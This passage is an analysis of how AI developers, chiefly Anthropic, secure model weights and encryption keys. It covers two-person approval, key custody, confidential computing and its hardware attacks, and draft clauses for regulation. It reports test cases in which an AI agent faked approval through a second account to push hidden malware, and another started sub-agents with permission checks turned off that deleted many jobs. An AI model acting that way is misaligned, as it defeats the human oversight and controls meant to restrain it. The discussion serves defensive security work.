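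If a rule asks only for approval of access, encryption or an outcome, one administrator may still control the key alone.

### Anthropic's two-party rule

In October 2024, Anthropic included multi-party authorization in a non-binding plan for future safeguards, aiming to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed two-party control among its main security improvements. Opus 4 was its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons.

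According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), access to the weights works as follows:

1. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason.
2. A second party authorises the request when the employee makes it.
3. The employee gets access for a limited period, after which the permission expires automatically.

The physical security key is a small login device, not the key that encrypts the weights.

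Two people have to agree before access begins, but the employee then works alone. If a colleague approves four hours of access so the employee can investigate a fault, the rule doesn't require anyone to approve each file the employee opens in that time. The rule therefore provides multi-person approval of access, much like using three operator cards to load a key into an HSM and then letting a program use the key.

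In May 2025 Anthropic referred to a "second party". Its February 2026 risk report described approval by "a second employee" for access to model weights "and other sensitive resources". The later wording makes it clearer that the approver must be a person. Encryption keys could count as sensitive resources, but Anthropic doesn't name them.

Now that AI agents can operate accounts, a rule is safer if it specifies people rather than accounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's next risk report, describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. The Institute gave AI models internet access and removed some of their safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a change containing hidden malware to an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for it. The agent exploited the same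 weakness as an administrator who creates two fictitious users to approve a payment, though it wasn't attacking model weights.

Approving an employee's access also doesn't determine what that employee's agents may do with it. rud.is describes another case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

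### Which insiders the rule is meant to stop

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to protect against. Its earlier policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider broadly, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who "can request time-limited access" to them. The definition doesn't require any special skill. An engineer who regularly asks a colleague to approve access to the weights is a sophisticated insider, so the ASL-3 standard doesn't aim to stop that engineer from stealing them.

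This exclusion is surprising because banks adopted two-person rules largely to stop trusted employees from abusing their access. But the main reason Anthropic gives for its rule is that an attacker who takes over one user's account is less likely to reach the weights. The attacker would also have to persuade or impersonate the second party. The rule may still deter a dishonest engineer, but the approver can judge the request only by the reason the engineer gives.

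Anthropic also requires a cryptographic signature on each change to the code that runs its security systems, and extra reviews for some changes. These rules matter because an engineer acting alone who could rewrite the approval software could remove the requirement for a second party. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes.

The two-party rule applies to employees, but the servers that run Claude also need the weights, and having people approve every server restart would be impractical. Anthropic also offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires partners to have security equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review and "access approval controls for model deployments". Its list of requirements for partners includes nothing about encryption keys.

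### Encryption without named key holders

Anthropic lists encryption of model weights among its network security measures, and its ASL-3 standard expects the weights' protection to include encryption. Neither passage has a rule about who may hold the keys, how many people must take part in exporting one, or whether a key backup must be split into components.

None of the ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the custody of encryption keys. The "hardware security keys" it lists are login devices. According to rud.is, the August report also lists ten controls, and none of them concerns key custody either.

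Anthropic's security programme draws on SP 800-53 and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and the company holds certifications including ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. Anthropic doesn't list SP 800-57, FIPS 140-3 or the payment industry's PIN requirements among its frameworks. An audit under one of the general standards might still examine key management, but Anthropic's published account doesn't show what it would require.

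One of Anthropic's main protections for weights depends on their size. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model and the security team could notice. For example, sending a one-terabyte file through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 800,000 seconds,

or just over nine days. A 256-bit key crosses the same connection in about 26 millionths of a second. The limit therefore makes stealing the weights much harder but does almost nothing to protect a key.

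Someone who steals only the key still needs the encrypted file, so encryption and the bandwidth limit can support each other. But a copy of the file may exist outside the bandwidth-limited network, such as a backup on a disk. A thief with that disk needs only the key, and the bandwidth limit won't delay stealing it.

Controls on weights also don't prevent unauthorised use of a model where it already runs. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed any weights. This resembles the earlier example of a stolen HSM credential, because the contractors could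 use the model without having the weights that the strongest controls protect.

### How firm Anthropic's commitment is

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but warns that the specifics may change. It could therefore replace two-party approval with another measure it considered at least as strong. The policy does not commit Anthropic to any particular arrangement for encryption keys.

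Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, or to report noteworthy changes. It also plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review doesn't cover how well the procedures work, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without testing whether one employee could bypass the approval system.

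Outsiders can't tell from the public reports whether the two-party rule has exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as a continuing task, so at least some controls had exceptions then. In the February 2026 report, it redacted part of a footnote on the two-party rule, citing public safety. According to rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report without identifying which six. Publishing a bypass would help attackers, but without the caveats, readers can't judge how often the rule applies.

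In its roadmap as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had tested prototypes and planned to move systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had also begun cryptographically signing all the model outputs it sends internally. Signing requires secret keys, so this gives Anthropic more keys to protect.

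### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, can make some voluntary commitments legally binding. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the act requires major developers to publish detailed safety and security protocols. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that developers would have to keep the commitments in their published frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It added that many companies already followed such practices.

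The legal force of a promise to require two-party approval depends on which document contains it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to separate frameworks for complying with laws such as SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic set out its compliance plan in December 2025. If Anthropic promised two-party approval in that framework and then abandoned it, California would have a stronger basis for a penalty than if the promise appeared only in a voluntary risk report.

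Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. eWeek gives leaked weights as an example. This duty gives developers a reason to keep records that would reveal a theft, though it doesn't require any particular control.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law, but Anthropic (2026) proposed one in June. The proposal's definition of a critical safety incident includes "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights", which is hard to apply when the weights are encrypted. Someone who copies only the encryption key hasn't exfiltrated any weights, so stealing the key may not meet this part of the definition, even though it could be harder than copying the encrypted weights. It is also unclear whether copying the encrypted weights counts if the thief has no key.

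The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice or by using other appropriate methods. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers are due to begin a year later. Those powers include demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering its recall.

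Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping the risk of unauthorised release, access and theft at an acceptable level until they publish a model's weights for download or securely delete them. The commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one whose weights are already public. ASIS, an association for security professionals, describes the required standard as "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

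These are mainly outcomes, though the Code also lists areas that the protection must cover. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analyses AI policy, these areas include unreleased model parameters (weights) and insider threats. The appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal" that the provider specifies, so two providers could sign the Code and choose different protections.

The Code's requirements may become stricter as industry practice improves. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". If leading developers began to require two custodians for every key export, a regulator could argue that a provider requiring only one had fallen behind the state of the art. Under the chapter, a less advanced method is enough only if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

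### From RAND's five levels to a draft standard

Much of the work on protecting weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. The report defines several security levels and sets benchmarks for reaching them (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Each level corresponds to the kind of attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks that the developer could probably stop |
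|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

A security level by itself describes an outcome, so a rule that required "SL4" but no specific controls would leave developers and auditors to decide who could hold the keys.

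Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. For models that automate research, it also recommends that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" shouldn't be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe much more easily. It expects this to require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive. This goal is much stronger than ASL-3, which doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic writes, however, that it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. According to rud.is, Anthropic thinks no leading developer can yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.

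The most detailed proposal for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank contributors including OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though this doesn't imply endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

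They wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning a set of additions and changes to NIST's catalogue for a particular use. It includes two rules that require more than one person:

- "Dual authorization for critical operations involving covered models", which are the models that the developer selects for SL5 protection.
- Two-person integrity in "Red Zones", the areas where protected information may be present. A person also needs the highest of five internal clearance levels to enter without an escort.

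Together these rules would make it harder for an employee to misuse weights after getting approval, because someone else would have to be present. The draft's definition of protected information includes "secrets" as well as models, so the rule on presence could also cover keys. The draft's architecture overview doesn't require split knowledge.

The draft does cite one of the key-management standards, FIPS 140-3. It requires developers to use network encryptors validated to at least Level 3 of that standard for links between SL5 facilities. Level 3's rule on entering cleartext keys as components would therefore apply to these encryptors, but they hold the keys that protect network traffic, not a key-encrypting key for stored weights.

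Each link needs two encryptors in sequence, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. This resembles a form of split knowledge in Revision 5 of NIST's key-management guide, in which two people each encrypt data with their own key. If one custodian controlled the first encryptor's keys and another controlled the second's, neither could decrypt the traffic alone. But the overview doesn't require different custodians, so one administrator could manage both devices.

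The SL5 design is also meant to keep cleartext keys and weights out of the server's memory, where an attacker could copy them. The AI chip would store keys securely and decrypt data only on the chip, so the server's main processor would never have the cleartext. Current chips don't fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor for protection, and that makers of commercial chips don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks.

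Two other parts of the design would create important keys. Only signed programs may run in the "Weight Enclaves", the isolated systems that hold the weights, so anyone who controlled the signing key could authorise a program that copies the weights. Transfers too large for an enclave's bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted disks, and the developer would need to send each disk's key safely to the other site.

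### NIST's work on AI systems

NIST is developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI. The project was originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* in October 2026, when it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The project treats model weights as one of the components to protect, and one of its five planned overlays is for developers. So far, NIST's project page has a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI (systems that make forecasts or classifications), but no draft of the developer overlay.

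NIST's outline *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the Moderate baseline of SP 800-53 controls. That baseline includes separation of duties but not dual authorization, so either the overlay or the organisation would have to add a two-person rule.

The Moderate baseline includes SC-12, a control on managing cryptographic keys. Its references include SP 800-57 and FIPS 140-3, which links the overlays indirectly to the key-management standards. But SC-12 lets each organisation define its own requirements for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying keys, so a developer could implement it and still let one person manage the key-encrypting key for its weights.

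NIST has also drafted SP 800-239, a publication on AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft analyses threats and security gaps in the infrastructure used to train and run models, and makes basic recommendations.

### The provisions compared

| Document and date | Force | What it asks of people | What it asks for keys or weights |
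|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Voluntary | A second party approves an employee's access to weights | Encryption, with no stated rule on key holders |
| Anthropic, risk report, February 2026 | Voluntary | A second employee approves access to weights and other sensitive resources | No control on the custody of encryption keys |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Voluntary | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | An outcome. No specific rule on encryption keys |
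| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Protection against insider threats | An outcome: an acceptable risk of theft, with protection for unreleased weights |
| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Binding | Developers publish a framework, keep to it and report serious incidents | Depends partly on the commitments in the developer's framework |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft, March 2026 | Voluntary draft | Dual authorization for critical operations, and two-person integrity in Red Zones | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for network encryptors, and secure key storage in AI chips |
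| NIST, overlay outline, January 2026 | Draft guidance | Separation of duties, through the assumed Moderate baseline | Key-management requirements that the organisation defines, through the same baseline |

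## Which clauses fit encrypted model weights

Rules for AI developers don't yet specify who may hold the keys that encrypt a model's weights, so a rule-writer would have to borrow clauses from banking or government standards. The clauses on generating, backing up, exporting and destroying a key fit the key-encrypting key in a developer's hardware security module (HSM) almost unchanged. They fit the weights themselves much less well, because many computers must hold the decrypted weights to run the model.

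### One model and its two keys

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters and stores each parameter in 2 bytes. The file is

2 × 10^12 × 2 bytes = 4 × 10^12 bytes, or 4 terabytes.

A program encrypts the weights file with a 32-byte data key, and an HSM encrypts the data key with a key-encrypting key. To run the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM and gets back the decrypted key. The server then decrypts the file and copies the weights into accelerators, the chips that run AI models. The table shows where a person could obtain a key or a decrypted copy.

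| Stage | What exists in usable form | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights, in accelerators and in copies saved along the way | Anyone who controls the training cluster or can read the saved copies |
| Encrypting the file | The weights and the data key, in a server's memory | Anyone who controls that server |
| Storing the file | Nothing | Nobody, without the HSM or a key backup |
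| Backing up the key-encrypting key | The key, if enough shares come together outside an HSM | The people who hold or can reach those shares |
| Loading the model | The data key and then the weights, in a server's memory | Anyone who controls the server or steals its credential for the HSM |
| Running the model | The weights, in accelerators | Anyone who can change the software there or use its debugging tools |
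| Research | Fine-tuned, compressed and test copies | Researchers with access, and any AI agents that work for them |

The HSM fully protects the weights only while they are in storage. It can't protect copies that the developer saved during training and never encrypted, and a copy from the last day of training may be worth almost as much as the finished model.

### Clauses that fit the key-encrypting key

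An HSM handles a 256-bit key the same way whether the key protects PINs or weights. The developer can therefore adopt the rules that the key must be generated inside a validated module, with no one person in control. It can also adopt the rule that the key may leave the HSM only in one of two forms, either as shares or encrypted under another key that no one person controls.

The backup needs more thought, because losing the key-encrypting key could make every encrypted copy of the model useless. With a 3-of-5 threshold, it could work as follows:

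1. The HSM splits the key with Shamir's scheme and writes each share to a separate smart card.
2. Five people each take one card and lock it in a safe that none of the others can open. Two work at one site, two at a second and one at a third.
3. If the HSM fails, three of the five bring their cards to a replacement. Each logs in separately and enters their share through a trusted channel.
4. The new HSM rebuilds the key internally, and the custodians compare a check value with the original.

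Any three of the five share holders can restore the key, so ten different groups can do it, but any two holders together learn nothing about the key from their shares. No site has enough shares to rebuild the key, and the developer can lose any one site and still have the three shares needed.

This holds only if nobody has more than one share. The payment industry's PIN rules would let one person hold two of the five shares, and that person would then need only one accomplice. The guidance reproduced in WithPCI's *3.7.6 Split knowledge and dual control for manual key management operations* limits each custodian of a 2-of-3 key to one share, counting any held in the past. The developer should apply the same limit to its 3-of-5 backup, although the guidance doesn't require this.

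Barker and Barker recommend keeping copies of keys in physically separate places and periodically checking each copy's integrity. Three custodians should also periodically practice restoring the key in a spare HSM.

Custodians who leave may have copied their shares. Once three of the original five have left, the developer should replace the key-encrypting key, on the assumption that those three could rebuild it together. Replacement is quick because the HSM only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key. But if someone copied the encrypted file and the old encrypted data key before the change, anyone with the old key-encrypting key can still decrypt those copies.

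Destroying a key can be an efficient way to erase the data it encrypts. Barker and Barker suggest it for large volumes of encrypted keys, and it works equally well for a 4-terabyte file with copies in several data centres. The developer has to destroy the key in every HSM and at least three of the five shares, since the two remaining shares reveal nothing about the key. If the same key-encrypting key protects other models, the developer should destroy every copy of this model's data key instead, including encrypted copies on backup tapes. Neither method affects weights that are already decrypted. Both should require two people, because one person acting alone could use them to sabotage the company.

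### The same clauses applied to the weights

The results are different for the data key, and different again for the decrypted weights.

| Clause | Key-encrypting key | Data key | Decrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate it inside a validated module | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit, because a training cluster produces them |
| Keep it whole only inside a module | Fits | Fails when an ordinary server decrypts the file | Fails whenever the model runs |
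| Outside a module, split it so that too few parts reveal nothing | Fits | Fits when people carry it by hand | Possible in storage, but adds little |
| Require two people for manual handling in cleartext | Fits | Fits | Fits certain acts, such as export |
| Replace it after a compromise | Fits | Fits, but the developer must re-encrypt 4 terabytes | Doesn't fit, because the thief can still run the stolen model |
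| Destroy every copy | Fits | Fits | Hard to verify, because there are so many copies |

Large models are already divided among many accelerators to run, but this isn't split knowledge. If 24 accelerators each hold a twenty-fourth of the weights, anyone who copies one accelerator's memory learns that part of the model exactly. This violates the no-information rule for the same reason that cutting a key into pieces does.

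The developer could split the weights themselves with Shamir's scheme, but each share would be as long as the file, so a 3-of-5 split of the 4-terabyte file would take up 20 terabytes. Encrypting the file and splitting a 32-byte key is much easier. With either method, a computer would still have to recover the complete weights before running the model.

Some cryptographic methods can compute on data while it stays encrypted or split into shares. They would be the closest equivalent of split knowledge for weights in use, but *OTRO* (2026), a paper on private AI inference, describes them as too slow for interactive use.

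### Why weights in use are different from keys in use

Barker and Barker require that keys in use "shall reside (and be used) within appropriate cryptographic modules". An HSM can follow this rule because it needs little memory and runs a limited set of commands. It can encrypt a thousand data keys without a command that reveals the key-encrypting key.

Accelerators aren't cryptographic modules of this kind. They run whatever program the operator loads, and a program that can compute with the weights can usually copy them too. There are also many more accelerators than modules. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so one copy of the example model needs at least 22 accelerators, which takes three servers with eight each. If the developer runs 100 copies to serve its customers, 2,400 accelerators hold decrypted weights at the same time.

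Researchers copy, fine-tune and evaluate weights every day, whereas custodians might handle a master key only a few times in its life, when they create it, back it up or restore it. Each fine-tuned version of the weights is another 4-terabyte secret that needs its own data key or a rule about sharing one.

A key is useless if one bit is wrong, but a model can tolerate small changes to all its weights. The developer might store each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes, which shrinks the example file to 1 terabyte and typically keeps most of the model's ability. A rule that protects "the weights file" might miss this smaller copy, even though it's easier to steal. The rule should cover any version that keeps a substantial part of the model's ability.

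### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing is the main attempt to give weights in use some of the protection that an HSM gives keys. It runs a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware that the server's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware also produces attestation, signed evidence of which chip and software are running. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a developer can make access to a model depend on this evidence. In the example, it would work roughly like this:

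1. The developer's staff build and sign the software that will run the model, encrypt the weights, and write a release policy that lists the acceptable hardware and software.
2. An operator starts the signed software on a server.
3. A verifier sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server can't reuse old evidence.
4. The server's processor and accelerators return signed evidence tied to that number.
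5. If the evidence matches the policy, a program called a key broker releases the data key to the server.

Without confidential computing, a thief with the server's credential could use any computer to request the data key from the HSM. With confidential computing, the thief would also need an approved machine running approved software. But the broker becomes a new target, because if the HSM gives it the data key in cleartext, whoever controls the broker can copy the key. It is safer for the HSM to re-encrypt the data key for the approved machine, much as a bank's HSM re-encrypts a PIN for the next link.

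A recent standard uses the same approach for weights that leave the developer's data centres. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest so that developers can control where customers decrypt a model. OPAQUE says it has run the protocol on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it uses synthetic attestations and a placeholder key in one ordinary program. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic evidence from an accelerator.

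Speed is no longer a strong objection to confidential computing for many uses. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same server with the protection on and off. Inference throughput fell by about 1 to 3 per cent when they configured the software well, but could fall by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Training on eight accelerators took about 10 to 13 per cent longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the field, and they didn't test whether the protection resists attack.

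The measurements also cover only one server, and the example model needs three. With the protection on, accelerators in different servers can't exchange data directly through the network card, so the overhead could be higher. Newer equipment may avoid this. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection across a rack of 72 accelerators. Each would need to hold only about 56 gigabytes of the example model.

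Published accounts differ on how the hardware protects weights inside the accelerator. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory, but the encrypted boundaries they list are all connections between components. *OTRO* describes the memory as isolated. In either case, the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

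An HSM at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above is designed to resist someone who opens its case. Memory encryption in server processors gives much less protection against physical attack. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory module and the motherboard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system.

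SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to run AI programs with no protection. This defeats the release policy in the example, because an attacker could use an extracted key to sign evidence that an ordinary computer is an approved machine, and the broker would send that computer the data key. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE's standard has the same limit, since a signature made with a stolen key is still valid.

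A second attack, DDRop, appeared in September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it uses a device that costs under $200 to build and blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old encrypted data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers overwrote the measurement that identifies the software a machine started with, so an attacker's software could pass as trusted. They also copied a protected program's memory in cleartext, but showed this only in TDX's default mode.

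Both attacks require physical access and control of the server's software. A remote hacker could carry them out with the help of a data-centre technician, but not alone. Intel (2025) considers physical attacks like TEE.fail outside the scope of its technology's protections, so the developer has to guard the building. A clause forbidding anyone to be alone with an open server would therefore protect the weights better than another approval at the HSM.

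Attestation can also fail without anyone opening a server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection so that a client checked a genuine machine but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. A key broker that relied on such a connection could send the data key to the compromised machine.

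Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the approved software could contain a flaw that lets someone copy the weights. Confidential computing lets a developer confirm which program is running, but the developer still has to decide whether that program is safe.

### Why a model load doesn't need two people

Rule-writers could easily misread "loading" in the payment standards. Custodians usually load a key by entering it into a device, perhaps once in several years, whereas a server loads a model by fetching and decrypting the weights, which can happen after every restart.

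PCI DSS 3.7.6 requires dual control only where staff manually handle cleartext keys. A payment HSM can process a million PINs a day without anyone approving them individually. The standard's definition of dual control, as reproduced by WithPCI, calls for at least two people both to manage a key and to authenticate its use. On its own, this could mean that two people must approve each use.

Requiring two people to approve every model load would also work badly. If the developer's servers loaded the model 200 times a day and each person spent two minutes on every request, the approvals would take over 13 hours of working time a day. The approvers would probably start approving requests without reading them, and the 400 approvals recorded each day would then be little evidence that anyone had checked the requests.

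The payment industry can allow automated use of keys without dual control partly because the keys stay in protected devices that limit what anyone can do with them. An ordinary server that decrypts weights into its own memory lacks that protection. The exemption for automatic loads should therefore apply only when the system releases the data key to hardware and software that people have already approved. For other loads, the developer should require a second person or stronger restrictions on the server.

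### Acts on weights that should need two people

Handling a cleartext key manually is dangerous because a person can take the key outside the device that protects it. Several operations on model weights carry the same danger.

| Act | Closest equivalent for a key | What the second person should check |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting decrypted weights from the protected systems | Exporting a cleartext key | The recipient, the purpose and whether an encrypted copy would do |
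| Copying a large part of the weights to a less protected cluster | Writing down a component | How much data the same person has already copied |
| Changing the release policy | Lowering an HSM's quorum | Which new machines or programs could get the data key |
| Signing new software to run the model | Changing an HSM's firmware | Whether the software could write the weights elsewhere |
| Opening a debugging session on a machine that holds decrypted weights | Opening a key-loading device | What the person does during the session |

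Changes to the release policy deserve the most attention, because a single change can affect thousands of later loads. If one engineer can add a program that writes the weights to a disk, they can load the model normally and take a copy without requesting an export.

SLSA's *Source*, part of an open standard for protecting software against tampering, already has a detailed rule for reviewing changes of this kind. At its highest level, it requires two trusted people to agree to every change in protected code. Their approval covers only the final version and a particular destination, so an engineer can't get a harmless program approved and then swap in one that copies weights. The system must also show reviewers clearly what will change. A developer could apply these conditions to its release policy as well as its software.

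A limit on copying should apply to the total one person copies over a period, including copies made by their AI agents. If the developer requires a second person only for requests above 50 gigabytes, an employee could take the 4-terabyte file alone in 80 requests of 50 gigabytes, or the 1-terabyte version in 20.

Moving the encrypted file doesn't need the same approval, provided the person who moves it can't get the data key. The payment rules treat encrypted keys similarly. But if an employee re-encrypts the weights with their own key, the transfer is as dangerous as a cleartext export.

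Researchers can also do much fine-tuning and evaluation without a second person if they use approved programs and only the results leave the protected system. A second person should review new code before it runs with direct access to the weights. The output needs a check too, because a fine-tuned model is itself a set of weights.

### Whether an AI agent can be one of the two

AI agents now do much of the daily work in AI laboratories, so developers will be tempted to let them approve requests. An agent can respond at any hour and check a long request against the policy without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. NIST's definitions would allow agents to be approvers because they use the word "entity", which can include a process.

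The payment industry has given the most direct guidance on whether AI systems should handle keys. PCI SSC's *AI Principles* advises that AI systems are unsuitable for roles that require formally accepting responsibility, including key custodian and management-level approver. It also advises keeping cryptographic keys away from AI systems, because they may reveal secrets in their output. Neither recommendation is a requirement of the standards.

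SLSA reaches a similar result by defining a trusted person as a human. However, it lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code. That condition isn't enough for an AI agent, because someone who can't change its code may still be able to influence it through a document or message it reads.

Other systems do count agents, but in ways that are easy to misinterpret. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* treats an AI agent's key for its payment service as an actor independent of the account's administrator, so a business with one employee can require that person to approve an agent's actions. This is a sensible way to supervise the agent, but it doesn't restrain the employee, who could tell the agent what to request and then approve the request.

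karectl's *Two-Person Review Rule* (2025), which covers the release of research data, counts an agent as one of the two reviewers. The other must be a human who isn't a researcher on the same project. A researcher makes the request, so two people still take part, and the agent adds a third check.

Adding an agent is safer than replacing a person with one, for the reason given in the earlier arithmetic on independence. Suppose each person has a 0.01 chance of misusing the weights in a year, and an agent would approve half of all improper requests, a figure used only for illustration.

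| Who must approve | Chance that misuse gets through |
|---|---|
| Two independent people | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| One person and the agent | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Two independent people and the agent | 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 |

Replacing the second person with this agent makes misuse 50 times as likely, while keeping the second person and adding the agent halves the risk. An agent that approved only 1 per cent of improper requests would match the second person in this calculation, but an insider might be able to try again. With 100 differently worded requests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of approval, the insider would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. They could also rehearse on another copy of the agent, which they can't do with a colleague.

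Two agents that run on the same model may also fail together, because a message that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The conflict of interest is greater when an agent runs on the model whose weights someone wants to export, because it would be approving the release of its own weights. PCI SSC recommends that companies consider an AI system as a possible malicious insider when they analyse threats. An agent in the UK tests faked an approval through a second account, which is a reason to take this recommendation seriously.

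For the acts in the table above, a rule should therefore require two people and not count agents. If an employee uses an agent to make a request, the employee is one of the two. If an agent makes a request on its own initiative, two people should approve it. Barker and Barker list the identity of a human or organisational sponsor among the details a system can record for a key with a non-human owner. A similar record for agents would help prevent people from approving their own agent's request as if it came from somebody else.

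PCI SSC accepts that agents may still provide information to a human approver, carry out an action after approval, and act without approval to contain an attack. For example, an agent that noticed an unusual series of model loads could stop the key broker from releasing more data keys, and two people could then decide whether to resume. Attackers might try to trigger such a stop to cause an outage, so the developer would have to weigh that risk against the chance of stopping a theft in progress.

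## Writing the requirements into rules for AI developers

The six clauses below illustrate how a rule-writer could apply the key-management standards to model weights. No legislature or standards body has adopted them. The closest published text is a control in the draft SL5 standard, where Thiergart and colleagues call for dual authorization, with emphasis on the most valuable models "or cryptographic keys protecting them". They let the developer choose which operations to cover, and accept either split knowledge or an approval workflow to enforce it. A developer that chose only the workflow could leave a whole key with one administrator, so the six clauses require split knowledge for keys and two-person approval for certain acts.

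### Six model clauses

> Clause 1 (scope). These clauses cover the weights of every model the regulator designates, any version that keeps a substantial part of the model's ability, and every key that can decrypt either. "Person" means a human being.

An assessor would ask for a list of the covered models, their fine-tuned and compressed versions, and the keys that protect each one. The assessor could then pick 20 large files from the developer's storage and trace each to its top key. Any copy that was unencrypted or missing from the list would be a failure. The regulator designates the models because a developer that made its own list could leave one out.

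> Clause 2 (keys). The developer shall generate and use key-encrypting keys in hardware modules validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. Outside a module, these keys shall be either encrypted under a key that also meets this clause or split into Shamir shares or XOR components. A data key may be in cleartext outside a module only on a machine approved under the release policy.

The evidence would be the certificate number, the installed firmware version, the module's settings and a failed attempt to export a test key in cleartext. The last sentence of the clause is a concession, because a complete ban would prohibit even ordinary loading of the model.

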